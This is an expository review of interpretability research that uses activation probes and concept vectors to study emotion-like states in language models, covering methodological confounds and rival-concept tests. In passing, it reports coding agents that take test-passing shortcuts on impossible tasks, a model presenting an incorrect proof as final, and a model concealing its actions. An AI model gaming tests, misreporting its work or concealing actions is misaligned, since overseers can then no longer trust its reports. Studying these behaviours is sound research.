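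Each model had four probes, for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness. Each probe was the difference in mean activations between answers written under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad, with every coordinate divided by its variance within the two groups. To test the probes inside the conversations, the models rewrote responses in, for example, "the happiest way possible". The new responses were scored with that instruction deleted and the earlier conversation kept. Scores were higher than under the opposite instruction in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and significantly higher in 31.

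After each response, the researchers made a copy of the conversation and asked the model how happy it was, from 0 to 9. In another copy, they asked how long its last response had been, also from 0 to 9. They compared the probe score at the start of each answer with the score at the same position in the model's next ordinary response. The median shift was 3.1 standard deviations both for questions about feelings and for the question about length.

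| Probe | Shift after asking about the feeling | Shift after asking about length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | −2.81 | −2.85 | 0.04 |
| Interest | −5.27 | −5.23 | −0.04 |
| Focus | −1.10 | −1.44 | 0.34 |
| Impulsiveness | 2.96 | 2.74 | 0.22 |

The question about length lowered the models' happiness scores almost as much as the question about happiness did. Without that control, asking models about their happiness would have seemed to make them much less happy. The format is the most likely cause of the drop, because all the questions used the same template and required a bare number as the answer. Asking about feelings but allowing an answer in ordinary sentences would test this.

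The reported size of the shift also depends on which standard deviation it is divided by. The researchers used the standard deviation of scores in ordinary responses. Scores after a rating question typically varied only a fifth as much, so dividing by their standard deviation would have made the reported shift about five times as large.

The study also found that from the first turn of a conversation to the tenth, average scores for happiness, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations, while the models' own ratings of these states rose. But much of the fall happened right after the first turn. Measured from the second turn, happiness fell by only 0.17 standard deviations instead of 0.63, and focus showed almost no fall. The first response follows a single message, so it differs from later responses in context as well as in stage.

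A probe's sensitivity can also change during a conversation. The gap in scores between responses written to sound interested and responses written to sound bored was 3.2 standard deviations at the first turn and 2.4 in later turns. A smaller difference late in a conversation may therefore be partly due to the probe becoming less sensitive.

For many of their confidence intervals, Martorell and Bianchi resampled whole topics, keeping together every turn of all eight models' conversations on each topic. These intervals therefore treat the 8,000 responses as 100 topics with many related measurements each.

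### Testing rival concepts

The ratings had some connection to the probes. Across all 32 combinations, a probe's score explained on average 1.0% of the variation in the matching rating when measured over the response before the question, and 8.4% when measured at the start of the answer. Steering with the probes during the exchange also changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 cases.

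An association between the happiness rating and the happiness probe may not show that the rating reflects happiness. When Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with all four probes, the rating was most strongly associated with its own concept's probe in only 9 of 32 cases. With four probes, chance alone would give 8 on average. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the happiness probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

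Weak or overlapping probes are unlikely to explain this result. The researchers correlated the probe scores at the opening token of each response with the scores over the rest of it. In 23 of 32 cases, a probe correlated more strongly with itself than with any of the other three. The probes can therefore distinguish the four concepts in ordinary responses, which the ratings mostly don't do.

The ratings were partly specific to their concepts. On average, a rating's association with its own probe was 0.08 below its association with the strongest rival. When the researchers shuffled which probe belonged to which concept, the shortfall averaged 0.15, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.013). One weakness of the study is that the probes are applied at the answer's opening token, where the model also computes the digit, so they may partly measure the rating itself.

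A *rival-concept test* checks whether a result is stronger for the named concept than for others that could explain the same texts. The best rivals share one property with the target. For anger, they could be urgency (also intense), disgust (also unpleasant) and bluntness (a matter of style).

In the invented example, the urgency gap between models A and B was 0.55 and the anger gap was 0.40. The researcher subtracts the urgency gap from the anger gap for each complaint and computes an interval for the average difference as before. The average is −0.15. Suppose the interval runs from −0.40 to 0.10. Because it includes zero, the two gaps are not clearly different, and the result supports "more agitated" better than "angrier".

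If the anger and urgency vectors overlap, part of the rise in urgency may only reflect the rise in anger. But at a cosine of 0.5, a 0.40 increase in anger would account for only about 0.20 of the 0.55 increase in urgency.

### Coding agents that run tests and write files

Scherbakov and colleagues used their concept vectors to follow coding agents, models that work on a task over many turns by choosing tools such as "write file" and "run tests". They gave three models two tasks that had no honest solution. One required adding 100,000 numbers in under a ten-thousandth of a second, and the other had tests that contradicted its instructions. Each model tried each task 32 times.

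Some scores varied with the agents' actions. In Qwen3-8B, the scores for sycophancy and confirmation bias rose on turns when the agent ran the tests and fell on turns when it wrote a file. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores for confirmation bias and acceptance of shortcuts followed the same pattern.

Test-running and file-writing turns also involve different kinds of text. For Qwen, the score is an average over the turn's reasoning. An agent about to run tests is probably thinking about whether its fix will work, while one about to write a file is thinking about code. For Llama, the score comes from the token that opens the turn, before the agent has written anything. The agent has usually just read that a file was saved if it is about to run tests, or a list of failed tests if it is about to write a file. The scores could change with these messages even if the agent's bias stayed the same.

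The researchers also chose the layers and token positions that gave the clearest contrast between writing and testing, so they call the curves "descriptive". They standardized the scores within each attempt, so the curves can show when a score was high during an attempt but not whether these agents were more sycophantic than agents on ordinary tasks.

Running the same agents on tasks with achievable tests would show how much of the pattern comes from the kind of turn. These scores are invented:

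| | Running tests | Writing a file | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Achievable task | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With these numbers, the kind of turn would account for 0.5 of the 0.6, and only 0.1 could come from the impossible task.

For acceptance of shortcuts, the existing addition task allows an even closer comparison. Code written only for the numbers in the tests could pass them without being able to add lists in general. The researchers could compare turns in which the agent runs the tests after such code with turns in which it runs them after an honest attempt. Since the agent runs the tests in both cases, the turns differ only in whether it took the shortcut beforehand.

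The average fear score rose over the whole attempt in all three models, which the researchers describe as consistent with an accumulating response to failure. But each point on the curve averages only the attempts that lasted that long, which can be as few as eight. If attempts with higher fear scores also last longer, the average will rise even if the score stays constant within each attempt. Choosing a turn and plotting only the attempts that reached it, from the start up to that turn, would remove this problem.

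### Preferred tasks and arousal

Anthropic's system card also compares emotion scores across tasks. Anthropic offered four of its models pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600, asked each model to complete the one it preferred, and turned the choices into a ranking. It then asked the models to do each task and recorded the emotion scores at the last token before the response.

Arousal scores were higher on preferred tasks in all four models, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.43. For valence, the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. The emotions most associated with preferred tasks included "ecstatic", but also "alarmed" and, in one model, "enraged". "Indifferent" and "resigned" were among the least associated. Anthropic concludes that the models represent heightened engagement on the tasks they prefer, but not necessarily positive feelings.

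This is in effect a rival-concept test. A researcher who had looked only at the "ecstatic" score would have concluded that models are happier when they get tasks they like.

The result also depends on the tasks. In an earlier experiment with 64 activities, Anthropic found that emotion vectors strongly predicted preferences, and it highlighted positive emotions in particular. Those activities varied widely in pleasantness, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. Of the 3,600 tasks, 3,170 were everyday requests such as coding and writing, which vary less in pleasantness. The two experiments also used different models, so the tasks may not fully explain the difference in results.

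Arousal may also be a proxy for task difficulty or urgent wording. Task difficulty, as rated by another model, was among the strongest predictors of preference, and people may describe difficult problems in more urgent language. The arousal scores come from just before the response, so they could reflect the request's wording. Comparing tasks of equal difficulty and urgency would show whether arousal still predicts preference.

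### Dimensions missing from the list

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, objects that a list of human emotions can only be used to detect what humans chose to include, so Anthropic's emotion scores may be "a projection of a richer space onto 171 human-chosen axes". An activation component perpendicular to all 171 vectors would not change any score, even if it determined what the model did.

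Peiris also questions what the scores mean when they do change. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" score rose while the model's attempts failed and fell when the model settled for a trivial case. The "satisfied" score then rose as the model presented an incorrect final proof. The model may represent emotions, but it may also represent situations that people usually describe in emotional words, such as "no options left" and "a way forward".

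To tell these apart, Peiris proposes measuring both emotion scores and sparse autoencoder features on the same episodes. The features come from the activations and don't depend on a list of emotions. Anthropic used them to examine cases where the model concealed its actions, but reported no emotion scores for those cases. If the emotion scores stayed flat while the features for concealment were active, the most important information would be missing from the list of emotions.

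The reply to the first objection is that a named measure doesn't need to be complete to be useful, just as a thermometer is useful even though it doesn't measure humidity. Scherbakov and colleagues take this position. They suggest building directions for the parts of activation space that matter to a particular question, and they warn against treating their 1,036 pairs as a full account of a model.

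The reply works for a claim like "B's answers are angrier than A's". It doesn't work for "A and B write alike", because two sets of outputs can have equal scores on every listed concept and still differ in other ways. A researcher can estimate how much the list misses. Let d be the difference between the average activations of the two sets, and Pd the part of d that some combination of the concept vectors can reproduce. The share of the difference that the list covers is

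|Pd|² / |d|²

In a space of 5,000 dimensions, 171 independent vectors would cover about 3.4% of a random difference. If they covered 40% of a measured difference, they would capture far more than expected by chance but still miss most of it. The missing part could be something unimportant, such as formatting, so the researcher should read the texts that differ most along it.

Completeness is also irrelevant to whether the "desperate" vector measures desperation. To test that, the researcher could build a vector for a rival concept, having few options left, from stories whose characters stay calm, such as a chess player in a lost position. If this vector's scores tracked the model's failed attempts more closely than the "desperate" vector's scores did, having few options left would be a better explanation than desperation.
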